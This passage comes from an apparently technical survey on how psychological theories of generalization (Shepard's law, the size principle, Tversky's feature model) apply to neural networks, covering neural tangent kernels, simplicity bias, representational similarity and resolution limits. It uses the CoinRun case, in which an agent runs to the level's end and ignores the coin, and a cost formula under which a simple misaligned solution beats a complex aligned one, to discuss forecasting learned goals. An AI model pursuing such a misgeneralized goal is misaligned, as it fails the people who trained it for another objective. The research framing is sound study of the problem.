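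Lewis and Frank suggest that participants who had already seen three Dalmatians still counted them as evidence when they later saw a single Dalmatian. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, mostly avoided this carry-over by giving different people different conditions. They tested 511 people and also found the effect whether the examples appeared one at a time or all at once, and even when the three examples were identical.

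If strong sampling explains the narrowing, the narrowing should depend on who chose the examples. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's test of this prediction. Across five experiments, people generalized more narrowly from examples presented by a knowledgeable teacher than from examples that came from a source without that knowledge, though the effect was smaller than in the original experiment.

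The evidence is much weaker for intervals on a scale. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee told 22 people a few temperatures at which a bacterium survives, then asked about 24 others. They gave more such temperatures and asked again, and did the same for soil acidity and an animal's foraging hours. When the outermost example stayed the same, the extra examples lowered people's estimates for cases beyond it by only 2.3 percentage points on average. In a second experiment with 20 people, the reduction was 3.0 points.

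Some of this difference is to be expected. Dalmatians are a small fraction of dogs, so the size principle strongly favours the narrower word. An interval of temperatures has many rivals of almost the same length, and Tenenbaum notes that narrowing should be slow in such cases. But the fitted models also indicated that many people gave the size principle little weight. Navarro and colleagues allowed each person a mixture of the two assumptions, in which an example has the likelihood

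(1 − θ)/N + θ/|h|,

where *N* is the number of possible cases and θ is the share of strong sampling. People differed widely. Some had a θ near 0 and barely narrowed at all, while others had a θ near 1. The cover story in the second experiment made no detectable difference to θ, although one version described a local guide choosing good fruit to offer and the other described the participant gathering fruit more or less at random. Navarro and colleagues suspect that this hint was too subtle.

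Even a small θ has a large effect over long training. In the number game with four examples, a θ of 0.2 reduces the advantage of the powers of two from about 4,800 to about 140. But with a θ of only 0.01, the advantage still exceeds 700,000 after 100 examples. A learner that trains on thousands of examples could therefore end up with the same narrow generalization whether it gives the size principle a lot of weight or only a little.

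### Tversky's objections to distance

The Bayesian account also addresses an older dispute about whether similarity behaves like distance. The distance between two points is the same in both directions and doesn't depend on what other points there are. In 1977 Amos Tversky showed that people's judgments of similarity violate both conditions. People considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. When asked which country was most like Austria, they tended to choose Sweden when the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary when Norway replaced Poland.

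Tversky proposed that people compare sets of features. In one version of his model, the similarity of *y* to *x* is

S(y, x) = f(shared) ÷ [f(shared) + α f(only y) + β f(only x)],

where *f* is the total weight of the features in each group, and α and β determine how much the unshared features count. If a feature is the same thing as a hypothesis (having the feature "even" means belonging to the set of even numbers), then the Bayesian formula for generalizing from *x* to *y* is a special case. The shared features are the hypotheses that contain both items, α is 0, and β is 1.

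Asymmetry follows without further assumptions. The player who considered only even numbers and powers of two generalized from 16 to 10 with strength 0.55. Generalization from 10 to 16 has strength 1, because the only hypothesis that contains 10, even numbers, also contains 16. Context can matter because feature weights change with the examples and with the priors that a situation brings to mind. But the account explains the effects of context only partly, because it places no limits on the priors.

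The size principle predicts that rarer features should have greater weight, since they correspond to smaller sets. If priors are about equal, a feature's weight should be inversely proportional to the number of objects that have it. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested this on existing similarity ratings. They found the weight for each feature, such as "has wings", that best explained the ratings, and compared it with the number of objects that had the feature. The correlations, taken on logarithmic scales, averaged −0.43 over 15 categories of words and −0.63 over 17 other data sets. For five sets of photographs, with features taken from a neural network, the average was about −0.42.

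The direction of the relationship was the same in almost every set, but its steepness varied widely, and Peterson and Griffiths found no explanation for this. Some of the strongest correlations were also based on very few features. The fish names in the second group had a perfect correlation of −1.00, but only two features had received any weight, and two points always lie on a line. The results aren't necessarily evidence for strong sampling either. Peterson and Griffiths describe an earlier derivation by Navarro and Perfors that doesn't assume random sampling. In that derivation, rarer features gain weight because learners look for features whose members are all highly similar to each other.

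### What is the size of a goal?

Applying the size principle to learned goals requires deciding what a goal contains. The category "dog" contains animals, and for a goal, a natural choice is the set of situation-outcome pairs that would count as success.

In a simplified CoinRun with ten places in a row, the level ends at place 10, and the coin and the agent's finishing point can each be at any place. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" each contain ten successful pairs of coin position and finishing point, one for each coin position. In training the coin is always at place 10, so every rewarded example is the same pair, which belongs to both goals. Because the goals are equal in size, the size principle favours neither, however long training lasts.

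This tie depends on which layouts the theorist counts. Adding one layout without a coin increases "reach the end" to 11 pairs and leaves "reach the coin" at 10. Each training example now favours the coin by a factor of 1.1, which compounds to about 14,000 after 100 examples. If the extra layout instead has two coins, neither at the end, "reach the coin" has 12 pairs and "reach the end" has 11. After 100 examples, the end is ahead by a factor of about 6,000. The forecast reverses even though the agent's training is identical in both cases and includes neither extra layout.

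The instructions in the number game limited the numbers to 100, which determined what to count when measuring a hypothesis's size. Nobody gives a trained agent a list of possible levels. A theorist could count only the training levels, but the two goals contain exactly the same pairs on those levels, so they would be tied again. Counting the situations the agent will meet after release would make the forecast depend on facts that could not have influenced its training.

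When one goal contains the other, the choice of situations can't reverse the preference, because the contained goal can never be larger. Most of the human evidence concerns nested cases, such as Dalmatians within dogs or powers of two within even numbers. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" overlap, but neither contains the other.

Both contain the narrower goal "reach a coin at the end of the level". In the original ten layouts, this goal has a single pair, so under strong sampling, each example multiplies its odds against each broader goal by ten. It soon dominates unless its prior is extremely low. But it can't be achieved in a level where the coin has moved, so the theory predicts only that the trained response will carry over weakly, with no preference between the coin and the wall. It doesn't explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent skilfully ran to the end.

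A strong enough prior could explain this, and the suggestion that training favours simple goals is a proposal about the prior. It concerns a different kind of size, the share of a network's possible parameter settings that would implement a goal, and goals with a larger share have the advantage. Under weak sampling, the number of situations in which each goal could succeed doesn't matter, so only the prior distinguishes between goals that fit all the training levels.

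If training is more varied and the coin is at place 3 in even one rewarded level, "reach the end" and "reach a coin at the end" no longer fit under either sampling assumption. "Reach the coin or the end" still fits, and has 19 pairs in the original ten layouts. The size principle favours "reach the coin" over this broader goal by a factor of 1.9 per example. Under weak sampling, the preference between them depends only on the prior until the agent reaches an end without a coin and receives no reward.

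## Whether training by gradient descent produces either rule

Both psychological rules describe a learner that weighs hypotheses by their probability, but a neural network has no explicit list of them. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. If a network follows either rule, that behavior must be a by-product of those adjustments.

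### What one training step changes elsewhere

Let f(x) be a network's output for input *x*, and let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes showing how much that output changes when each parameter increases slightly. (This list is called the gradient, and has nothing to do with a generalization gradient.) One step of gradient descent on the example *x* changes the parameters by

−η ℓ′ ∇f(x),

where η is the learning rate and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The same parameters also produce the output for every other input, so the step changes the output at *x′* by approximately

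−η ℓ′ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The kernel *K* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. It is large when the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. The output at *x* changes by −η ℓ′ K(x, x), so the fraction of the change that carries over to *x′* is K(x, x′)/K(x, x). This ratio is the generalization gradient for a single training step.

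Nothing so far makes the ratio fall with distance. The model f(x) = ax + b, with parameters *a* and *b*, has the kernel xx′ + 1. After a gradient step on *x* = 1, the output at 3 changes twice as much as the output at 1, and the output at −1 doesn't change. Any fall-off has to come from the design of the network and from what it has already learned.

In 2020 Pedro Domingos added up these changes over a whole training run, assuming infinitely small steps. He found that the final output for a new input is the output before training plus a contribution from each training example, weighted by the kernel at each moment of training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to the methods developers use, including Adam and training on small random batches. This version assumes a smooth network and describes the average output,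 with an error proportional to the learning rate. Because it places almost no restriction on the kernel, it covers many models but predicts no particular curve.

### A kernel close to Shepard's curve

Mathematicians can calculate the kernel for suitably initialized networks with infinitely wide layers. As the layers of such a network become wider, each parameter needs to change less during training, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel keeps its initial value. This fixed kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Training the infinitely wide network with a squared-error loss is equivalent to kernel regression, a standard statistical method.

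*On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman et al., 2020) compares the neural tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, which has the same formula as Shepard's curve: e^(−cd), where *d* is the distance between two inputs and *c* is a constant. The paper studies fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and all inputs to the network are scaled to the same length. Under these conditions, the paper proves that kernel regression can produce exactly the same set of functions with either kernel if the network has two layers. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (Chen and Xu, 2020) proves the same result for any number of layers. The Gaussian kernel produces a smaller set, containing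 only very smooth functions.

The proof depends on how the kernels behave very close to the trained input. There, the neural tangent kernel and the Laplace kernel both fall in proportion to distance, which gives them a sharp peak, whereas a Gaussian is nearly flat. But two kernels can share this peak and still differ farther away. The table shows the fraction of a change that carries over, calculated from the formula Chen and Xu use, for networks with trainable bias terms (β = 1 in their notation).

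| Angle between inputs | Distance | Two-layer network | Six-layer network | Laplace kernel, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The six-layer kernel falls steeply at first, then levels off well above zero. Its shape is nearly exponential: the curve 0.25 + 0.75e^(−1.15d) stays within about 0.01 of it at each of these distances. Geifman and colleagues also had to shift and rescale the Laplace kernel to match it to a six-layer network. The two-layer kernel belongs to the same function space as the Laplace kernel, but it falls slowly at first and faster in the middle, more like a Gaussian. The theorems therefore don't establish that wide networks generalize exponentially.

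Practical performance doesn't settle the matter either. On 90 small data sets, Geifman and colleagues reported average accuracies of 82.0 per cent for the neural tangent kernel, 81.1 per cent for the Laplace kernel and 81.0 per cent for the Gaussian kernel. These tests used new cases of the same kind as the training data, so they hardly probed the large distances at which the kernels differ most.

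### Distance in the input, and features that change

The distance in these theorems is between raw inputs, such as the pixel values of two images. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes only a small part of the screen, so a kernel based on pixel distance would carry the trained action over almost unchanged. This happens to fit an agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end. But a small obstacle also changes only a small part of the screen, so an agent that generalized this way would overlook it too, and couldn't have run through the levels as skilfully as Langosco and colleagues' agent did.

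Networks of practical size avoid this problem by changing their features, the properties of the input that their internal units respond to. A fixed kernel can't represent this process. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) treats this as the main conceptual limit of the neural tangent kernel, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes part of the criticism, arguing that features can be defined so that they evolve even when the kernel is fixed, but the kernel itself still doesn't adapt to the task.

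Guo and colleagues measured how the kernel changes during training in ordinary networks. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish points on a circle from points in a slightly smaller disk inside it. For each of several chosen points, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance came from both classes. The 100 nearest by the network's kernel at the end of training came mostly from the chosen point's own class. The kernel changed in the same way in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Before training, its high and low values were mixed across classes, and afterwards it was high within each class and close to zero between classes.

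After training of this kind, a further update on one image of a 3 would strongly affect other 3s but hardly affect 8s, even an 8 that shared more pixels with that image. This resembles the shift of attention that Nosofsky proposed for human learners. The kernel at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to later generalization. To predict how a behaviour will spread, a researcher would need the kernel of the model that is about to learn it, and some assurance that the kernel won't change much as the model learns.

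The learned similarities also become unreliable outside the training data. When Guo and colleagues trained a network on only the digits 0 to 4, its gradients did not group the digits 5 to 9 into distinct clusters. In a network trained on all ten digits, the letters M, N, U, V and A had uniformly low similarity to every digit. The network was more accurate on printed digits that had higher similarity to the handwritten ones.

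A model's response to an unfamiliar input may not fade even when the input has low similarity to the training examples. In another of Guo and colleagues' experiments, a network of six ReLU units learned the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. One unit responded only to inputs above 2, so no training example activated it and training never adjusted it. It still contributed to the output when test inputs exceeded 2. The network's error was higher than when all six units were active somewhere in the training range. A similarity theory predicts how much of a learned response carries over to such an input, but the output also depends on parameters that training left at their starting values.

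### Several examples under a fixed kernel

A kernel also determines how a network combines examples. Early in training, when the network doesn't yet fit any example, each update adds its own curve to the output. As the network learns to fit an example, the loss on it levels out, so repeating that example adds less and less, approaching nothing.

Suppose a regression uses the Laplace kernel on a line, its output is 0 everywhere before training, and the target is 1 for every example. Once the regression fits all the examples, its output at distance *d* beyond the outermost one is exactly e^(−cd). With *c* = 1, the output is 0.37 at a distance of one unit, whether there is one example or eight, and whatever range they span. The Bayesian learner produced the same values under weak sampling. The kernel gives Shepard's curve for a single example, but adding more examples from the same range doesn't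 narrow the curve.

### When the loss rewards smaller hypotheses

The kernel calculation assumes a loss that compares outputs with labels. A different loss can reproduce the size principle directly. Suppose a model is trained to generate numbers in the number game, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each example. If it spreads its probability evenly over a set of size |h|, its loss on each example in the set is log |h|. After four powers of two, the total loss for "even numbers" is 4 × log(50/6) higher than for "powers of two". This difference is the logarithm of about 4,800, the size principle's ratio for the same examples.

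Hsu and Griffiths studied the two kinds of learning in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (2009). A generative learner estimates how probable each sentence is, while a discriminative learner only estimates whether a sentence is grammatical. They invented a language with four verbs and three word orders, and never presented the fourth verb in the second order. The generative model classified this missing combination as ungrammatical, because it would probably have appeared if it were grammatical. The discriminative model, a logistic regression, classified it as grammatical, because the verb and the word order had each usually been grammatical in other combinations.

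They then taught the language to 22 people. Everyone received the same sentences and was told which were grammatical. One group heard the grammatical sentences from an adult speaker and the ungrammatical ones from a child. The other group guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then learned the answer. The first group overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination of verb and word order, while most of the second group accepted it. However, the second group used that word order in only 20 per cent of the sentences they produced with the verb, which suggests that people's judgments of what is allowed can generalize differently from what they produce.

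*Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) states that learning a distribution over sentences assumes strong sampling, while learning a mapping from sentences to labels assumes only weak sampling.

Hsu and Griffiths don't apply this distinction to language models, so doing so is an inference. Language models first learn by next-token prediction, in which the loss is the negative log-probability of each successive word or word fragment. When the loss covers whole documents, it includes any questions in them. In fine-tuning, developers commonly compute the loss only on the response and treat the prompt as given. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what the model does in a situation, not on how likely that situation was. Neither response-only fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning penalizes a hypothesis for covering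 many prompts or situations that never came up.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer in rhyme, and all the training prompts are medical questions. The model might learn to rhyme always, or only when the question is medical. Both rules give the same probability to every training response, so a loss on responses can't distinguish them. The loss does favour a narrow range of responses, because a model that gives some probability to prose has a higher loss on every example than one that gives it all to verse. On this argument, fine-tuning should narrow the range of responses the model writes, but not the range of prompts that elicit them.

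Including the prompts in the loss may not be enough to change this. The loss on a whole document is the sum of two parts,

−log p(prompt) − log p(response | prompt),

and the second part is the same as before. A model could learn from the first part that medical questions are common, while still learning to rhyme in answer to anything. The size principle would limit the rhyming only if the model treated the prompts and responses as evidence about one thing, such as a source that writes medical verse and nothing else. So a loss on whole documents makes a narrow generalization possible, but the network's structure and previous learning determine whether it happens.

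### What a pretrained model may have learned about examples

A language model's current loss may be a poor guide to its sampling assumption, because the model has already learned from a vast number of documents, many of which contain examples that someone chose for a reason. When a textbook lists three Dalmatians, the next item is more likely to be a Dalmatian than a poodle. Predicting such lists well requires something close to strong sampling, and the model may apply the same assumption to examples in its prompt. This tendency could carry over to fine-tuning if the model's features already connect the training prompts with a particular kind of source.

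Previous training can give a network something like a Bayesian prior. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) generated many artificial languages from a Bayesian model that favours simple rules. They repeatedly trained a copy of a network on one of the languages, tested it, and adjusted the original's starting parameters so that the next copy would learn better. The network then learned 56 new languages from about as few examples as a Bayesian learner, whereas an otherwise identical network without this preparation needed about ten times as many. Both networks went through the same final training procedure, so the difference came entirely from their starting parameters.

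This makes the objection plausible but doesn't establish it. McCoy and Griffiths prepared their network to learn new languages quickly, which ordinary pretraining doesn't do. They also used next-word prediction throughout and didn't test whether a network can infer how someone chose its examples. Experiments are needed to determine whether pretrained models narrow their generalizations as they see more examples.

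### A bias towards simple functions

If the loss doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses that fit, the network's prior has to. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured such a prior in small networks. Each network took seven binary inputs and gave a binary output, so a function was simply a list of 128 outputs, one for each possible input. The researchers set the parameters at random 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. They measured a function's complexity *K* by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of outputs. The probability of a function had an upper limit of about

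2^(−aK + b),

where *a* and *b* are constants. Simple functions were therefore enormously more likely than complex ones.

The bias has to be this strong because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra unit of complexity. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions fitted the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, while a network with the usual strong bias did well when the target function was simple. When the researchers weakened the bias by starting from larger random parameters, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but the network generalized significantly worse on simple targets.

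By combining this prior with Bayes' rule, Mingard and colleagues could largely predict which functions gradient descent would find. Their likelihood is 1 if a function fits every training example and 0 otherwise, so only the prior distinguishes among the functions that fit. Weak sampling gives the same likelihood, though they don't discuss sampling assumptions.

Simplicity and size are easy to confuse because the simpler hypothesis is often also the smaller one. "Powers of two" is both simpler and smaller than an arbitrary collection of 50 numbers that includes them. But swapping every yes and no in a list of outputs leaves its complexity almost unchanged, so "powers of two" and "everything except powers of two" are about equally simple, although the first has 6 members up to 100 and the second has 94. The simplest rule is to give the same response in every case, and if that response is yes,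 the rule is also the largest.

The forum post explains CoinRun with a claim about this kind of prior, that simple goals occupy a larger share of the possible parameter settings. Mingard and colleagues' results support this mechanism for lists of binary outputs, but not for goals. Their measure of complexity also requires a fixed list of inputs. To apply it to an agent, a theorist would have to decide which levels to include, as when measuring the size of a goal, and then show that running to the end is simpler than reaching the coin.

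A bias towards simplicity can even favour a rule that fits the training data slightly worse. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a choice between a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one. For a Bayesian learner with *n* examples, each solution has a cost of approximately

n × (average loss) + λ × log n,

where λ measures complexity, and the learner prefers the solution with the lower cost. If the aligned solution has an average loss 0.01 lower but a λ that is 5 higher, the misaligned one remains ahead until there are about 4,200 examples. The formula describes Bayesian learning, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the solutions that a Bayesian learner would prefer.

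When both solutions fit equally well, the first term cancels out and more data strengthens the preference for the simpler one. In the rhyming example, suppose "always rhyme" has a λ 5 lower than "rhyme when the question is medical". Doubling the number of medical examples multiplies the odds in favour of always rhyming by 2^5, or 32. If a tenth of all questions are medical, the size principle instead multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower rule by ten with each example. A learner subject to both effects would eventually rhyme only on medical questions, but one that assumes weak sampling would not, however many medical questions the developer added. Examples of prose answers to non-medical questions would rule out "always rhyme" for either learner.

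## Do networks' internal distances match human similarity?

Neither psychological theory specifies a similarity space for a neural network, but the obvious candidate is the network's own representation space. When a network processes an image or a sentence, each internal unit takes a numerical value called its activation. The activations are the input's coordinates in this space, which has one dimension per unit.

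If a network's internal distances matched human similarity, a theorist could draw on decades of research into how people generalize. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines representational alignment as the degree to which two systems' internal representations agree. The paper lists as an open problem whether increasing this alignment would also make the systems behave more alike.

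### Comparing two sets of distances

Researchers can compare how a network and a human mind arrange the same inputs, even though nobody can match the network's units one by one with parts of the mind. In 2008 Kriegeskorte and colleagues built a method on this idea, representational similarity analysis (RSA). The researcher runs *n* inputs through the network, records the activations in one layer, and computes the distance between every pair of inputs, which gives n(n − 1)/2 distances. People rate the similarity of the same pairs, and the researcher calculates how strongly the two lists correlate. Many studies use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. For example, suppose people rate a cat and a dog as the most similar of three pairs, a dog and a trout next, and a cat and a trout last. Network distances of 2, 5 and 7 would match this order perfectly, and so would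 2, 3 and 100.

Much of the later work with photographs starts from a 2018 study by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths. They collected ratings for six sets of 120 images: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Ten people rated each pair. (Marjieh and colleagues' test of Shepard's law used three of these sets.) Similarities taken from image-classifying networks partly predicted the ratings, and the prediction improved when the researchers gave each feature its own weight. The similarity of images *i* and *j* is then

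s(i, j) = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk,

where f_ik is the activation of unit *k* for image *i*, and the weights w_k are those that best fit the human ratings.

These weights play the same role as the attention weights in Nosofsky's model. The improvement suggests that the networks had learned many of the features people use, but weighted them differently. Reweighting is useful for modeling human similarity but less useful for predicting what the network will do, because the network still processes images with its original weighting of those features.

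### Twenty-four vision models

Carstensen, Favila and Frankland (2025), in *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization*, tested whether unweighted distances would produce Shepard's curve. They used all six image sets and 24 existing vision models from eight families, some trained to classify images, some to match images with text, and others to find structure in unlabelled images. For each pair of images, they computed the cosine distance between the activations in the model's final hidden layer, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations and so ignores their overall size. They sorted the pairs into 100 bins by distance, averaged the human ratings in each bin, fitted four curves to the averages, and tested each curve on data left out of the fit.

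| Curve | Variance explained (R²) | Typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.68 | 0.102 |
| Exponential | 0.82 | 0.075 |
| Quadratic | 0.84 | 0.072 |
| Gaussian | 0.85 | 0.064 |

A quadratic can bend either way, and more than 83 per cent of the fitted quadratics bent in the direction Shepard predicted, steep at first and then flatter. When the researchers measured the distance between images pixel by pixel, no curve reliably fit better than the straight line across all six sets.

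Carstensen and colleagues also used multidimensional scaling to build a psychological space from the human ratings and checked how well the models' distances predicted distances in that space. The models' distances explained about 87 per cent of the variance, compared with 8 per cent for pixel distances. This didn't require training on human similarity judgments. DreamSim, which had such training, did no better than the other models.

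In *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, a companion study of 26 models, Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) looked at where the curve arises. In the network VGG11, the curved fits were reliably much better than the straight line only in the last four hidden layers. The gradients of models trained to match images with text were consistently among the most similar to the human ones. But distances between the category names alone (such as "tiger") gave much weaker fits, so the resemblance can't come only from knowing which kinds of animal are alike.

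The 87 per cent figure describes averages over bins, and averaging removes most of the scatter among individual pairs. Each set has 7,140 pairs, or about 71 per bin if they are evenly spread. Suppose distance explained only 10 per cent of the variance among individual pairs. Among averages of 71 pairs, it would explain

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/71) ≈ 0.89,

or 89 per cent. Carstensen and colleagues found the same curves without binning, but the fits were poorer. The contrast with pixels is still good evidence that the models' distances reflect human similarity. A prediction about one particular pair, however, could be much less accurate than the headline figure suggests.

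The results also don't specifically support Shepard's formula. Carstensen and colleagues count both the exponential and the Gaussian as support for his law, but his derivation from consequential regions can't produce a curve that starts out level, as the best-fitting Gaussian does. Whether the curve is exponential or Gaussian also depends on how one measures distance. If all the activation vectors have the same length, the cosine distance between two of them is proportional to the square of the straight-line distance, so an exponential in cosine distance is a Gaussian in straight-line distance. Using a network's own activations removes much of the theorist's freedom to adjust the distances, but the theorist must still choose among several standard measures.

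The fitted curves underestimated the similarity of pairs that people rated as very similar. For example, two photographs of giraffes may lie farther apart in a network than in human psychological space. The error appeared in every model and every image set. Any imperfect fit would produce some of this error, because selecting the pairs with the highest ratings also selects those whose ratings happen to exceed the prediction. If the rest reflects a real difference, the networks' distances are least human-like for the pairs that people find most similar.

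### A straight line from AlexNet

Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found a roughly straight gradient in an earlier study, *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network for classifying images, to sort photographs into 15 kinds of animal. Of the 3,019 photographs, 1,825 showed camouflaged animals. The network's last layer has one unit for each kind, and the most active unit determines its answer. They used these 15 activations to map the images in three dimensions. For each kind of animal, they plotted the matching unit's activation against an image's distance from the centre of that animal's region.

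When the researchers took the average position of the images as the centre, the points split into two branches, one falling with distance and the other rising. They then searched the map for centres from which the activation fell steadily, and the decline from these centres was close to a straight line. Any centre the search found was certain to give a falling curve, so only the curve's shape is a finding. Even the shape is partly a result of the method, because the researchers made the map from the same activations that they plotted on it. Moving across such a map in the direction of the "bear" activation will tend to change that activation linearly.

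This result is compatible with the one for the 24 vision models because the two studies measured different things. Carstensen and colleagues plotted human ratings against the distance between two images, while Rustom and colleagues plotted the network's response against the distance from a centre they had chosen.

The shape of the generalization curve also depends on whether the response is measured in activations or odds. AlexNet converts its last activations into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the odds of "bear" over "canine" are e^(a_bear − a_canine), where each *a* is an activation. If the bear activation falls by *k* for each unit of distance and the canine activation stays the same, the odds at distance *d* are e^(−kd) times the odds at distance zero. A linear decline in activation therefore produces an exponential decline in odds, the same shape as Shepard's generalization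 curve.

Rustom and colleagues also tested a network trained only on clear photographs. It classified 83 per cent of new clear photographs correctly, but only 52 per cent of camouflaged ones. The camouflaged animals fell on the same line as the clear ones, mostly towards its lower end, so distance from the centre was related to the network's response even for images unlike its training data. This distance still doesn't forecast the response, because the researchers had to run an image through the network to place it on the map, and the activations they recorded already contained the response.

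### When everything distant looks the same

Similarity between distant inputs is small, and a network may not be able to measure it precisely. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, study what follows if a model can't distinguish degrees of similarity beyond some distance ε, which they call its resolution. In their simplest version, two inputs have a similarity of 1 if they are within ε of each other and 0 if they aren't.

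They compare performance on two tasks. In the generalization task, the model receives two items and a probe and has to choose the item closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the model has to choose that item. In both tasks, the model chooses each item with probability proportional to its similarity to the probe, and guesses if both similarities are zero.

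Let *b* be the fraction of all inputs that lie within ε of the probe, and suppose it is the same for every probe. In the generalization task, exactly one item is in range with probability 2b(1 − b), and the model then chooses correctly. Otherwise it guesses. Its probability of success is

p_S = 2b(1 − b) + ½ [1 − 2b(1 − b)] = ½ + b − b².

(If some regions are more crowded than others, *b* varies, and its variance must be subtracted from this figure.) In the identification task, the wrong item is also in range with probability *b*, and the model then has to guess. Its probability of success is

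p_I = 1 − b/2.

| Fraction of inputs in range (*b*) | Generalization | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Widening the range improves generalization but worsens identification up to *b* = 0.5, and beyond that it worsens both. With *n* items instead of two, the probability of correct identification is [1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*]/(*nb*), which is 0.20 for *b* = 0.5 and ten items. The tradeoff comes from the limited resolution. A model that could compute an exact exponential at any distance would do better on both tasks with a steeper curve, because it could still compare two extremely small similarities.

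Nurisso and colleagues found this trade-off in two trained networks. The first, a small network, learned to judge which of several points on a circle was closest to a probe. Its learned similarity fell almost linearly with distance and then stayed at zero, because its ReLU units turn negative values into zero. The second network learned to identify bird species and to judge which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative of a third. Giving the second task more weight in training improved the network's performance on that task but worsened its identification of species.

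Nurisso and colleagues also asked three small language models which of two people was born closer to a given year. The models did worse the further that year was from both birth dates, which is consistent with a resolution of about 70 to 80 years. This is evidence that language models have limited resolution, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet shown the trade-off itself in large models.

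Limited resolution would make it harder to forecast a model's goal in situations very unlike its training. If two possible outcomes are both out of range of all the model's training data, its similarities don't distinguish between them, even if one is much farther away than the other. A theory based on those similarities would then predict no preference, and the model's behavior would depend on something else.

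### Matching people and predicting the model

Most of these studies relate human judgments to distances inside a model. To forecast a learned goal, a researcher needs to know how those distances relate to how much the model's response to one input changes when it is trained on another. Human similarity ratings could fall exponentially with a network's internal distances while the network's own generalization followed a quite different curve.

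A simple case shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a developer keeps a network fixed and trains only a new output layer on top of it. The output is f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations for input *x*, and *w* is the list of adjustable weights. The slope of the output with respect to each weight is the matching activation, so the kernel from the previous section is

K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′).

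If the two lists, treated as vectors, have the same length, the fraction of a training step's effect that carries over from *x* to *x′* is the cosine of the angle between them. This equals 1 minus their cosine distance, so the fraction falls in a straight line as that distance grows. People's similarity ratings can follow a curve over the same distances in the same network.

If the developer trains the whole network, the activations in one layer no longer determine the kernel, because it also depends on how the earlier layers' parameters affect the output. The distances may change as the network learns. Researchers have tested whether activation distances still predict how a trained behaviour will spread in fine-tuned language models.

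### What the distances can hide

Distances inside a network may also be a poor guide to what it computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for new lists. But the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5 per cent, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*.

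If each property shifts the activations in its own direction, and both of its values are equally common, the property's share of the variance is proportional to the square of the shift. Two inputs that differ only in the easy property are then about three times as far apart as two that differ only in the hard one. The network gives opposite answers about the hard property for the second pair, but someone looking only at distances might conclude that the network barely uses that property.

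The same imbalance distorts comparisons between networks. In RSA, a network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property, and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Networks trained on the same hard properties looked less like each other than like networks that had learned only easy ones. Like easy properties, those that were more common in the training data or that a network learned earlier took up more of the variance.

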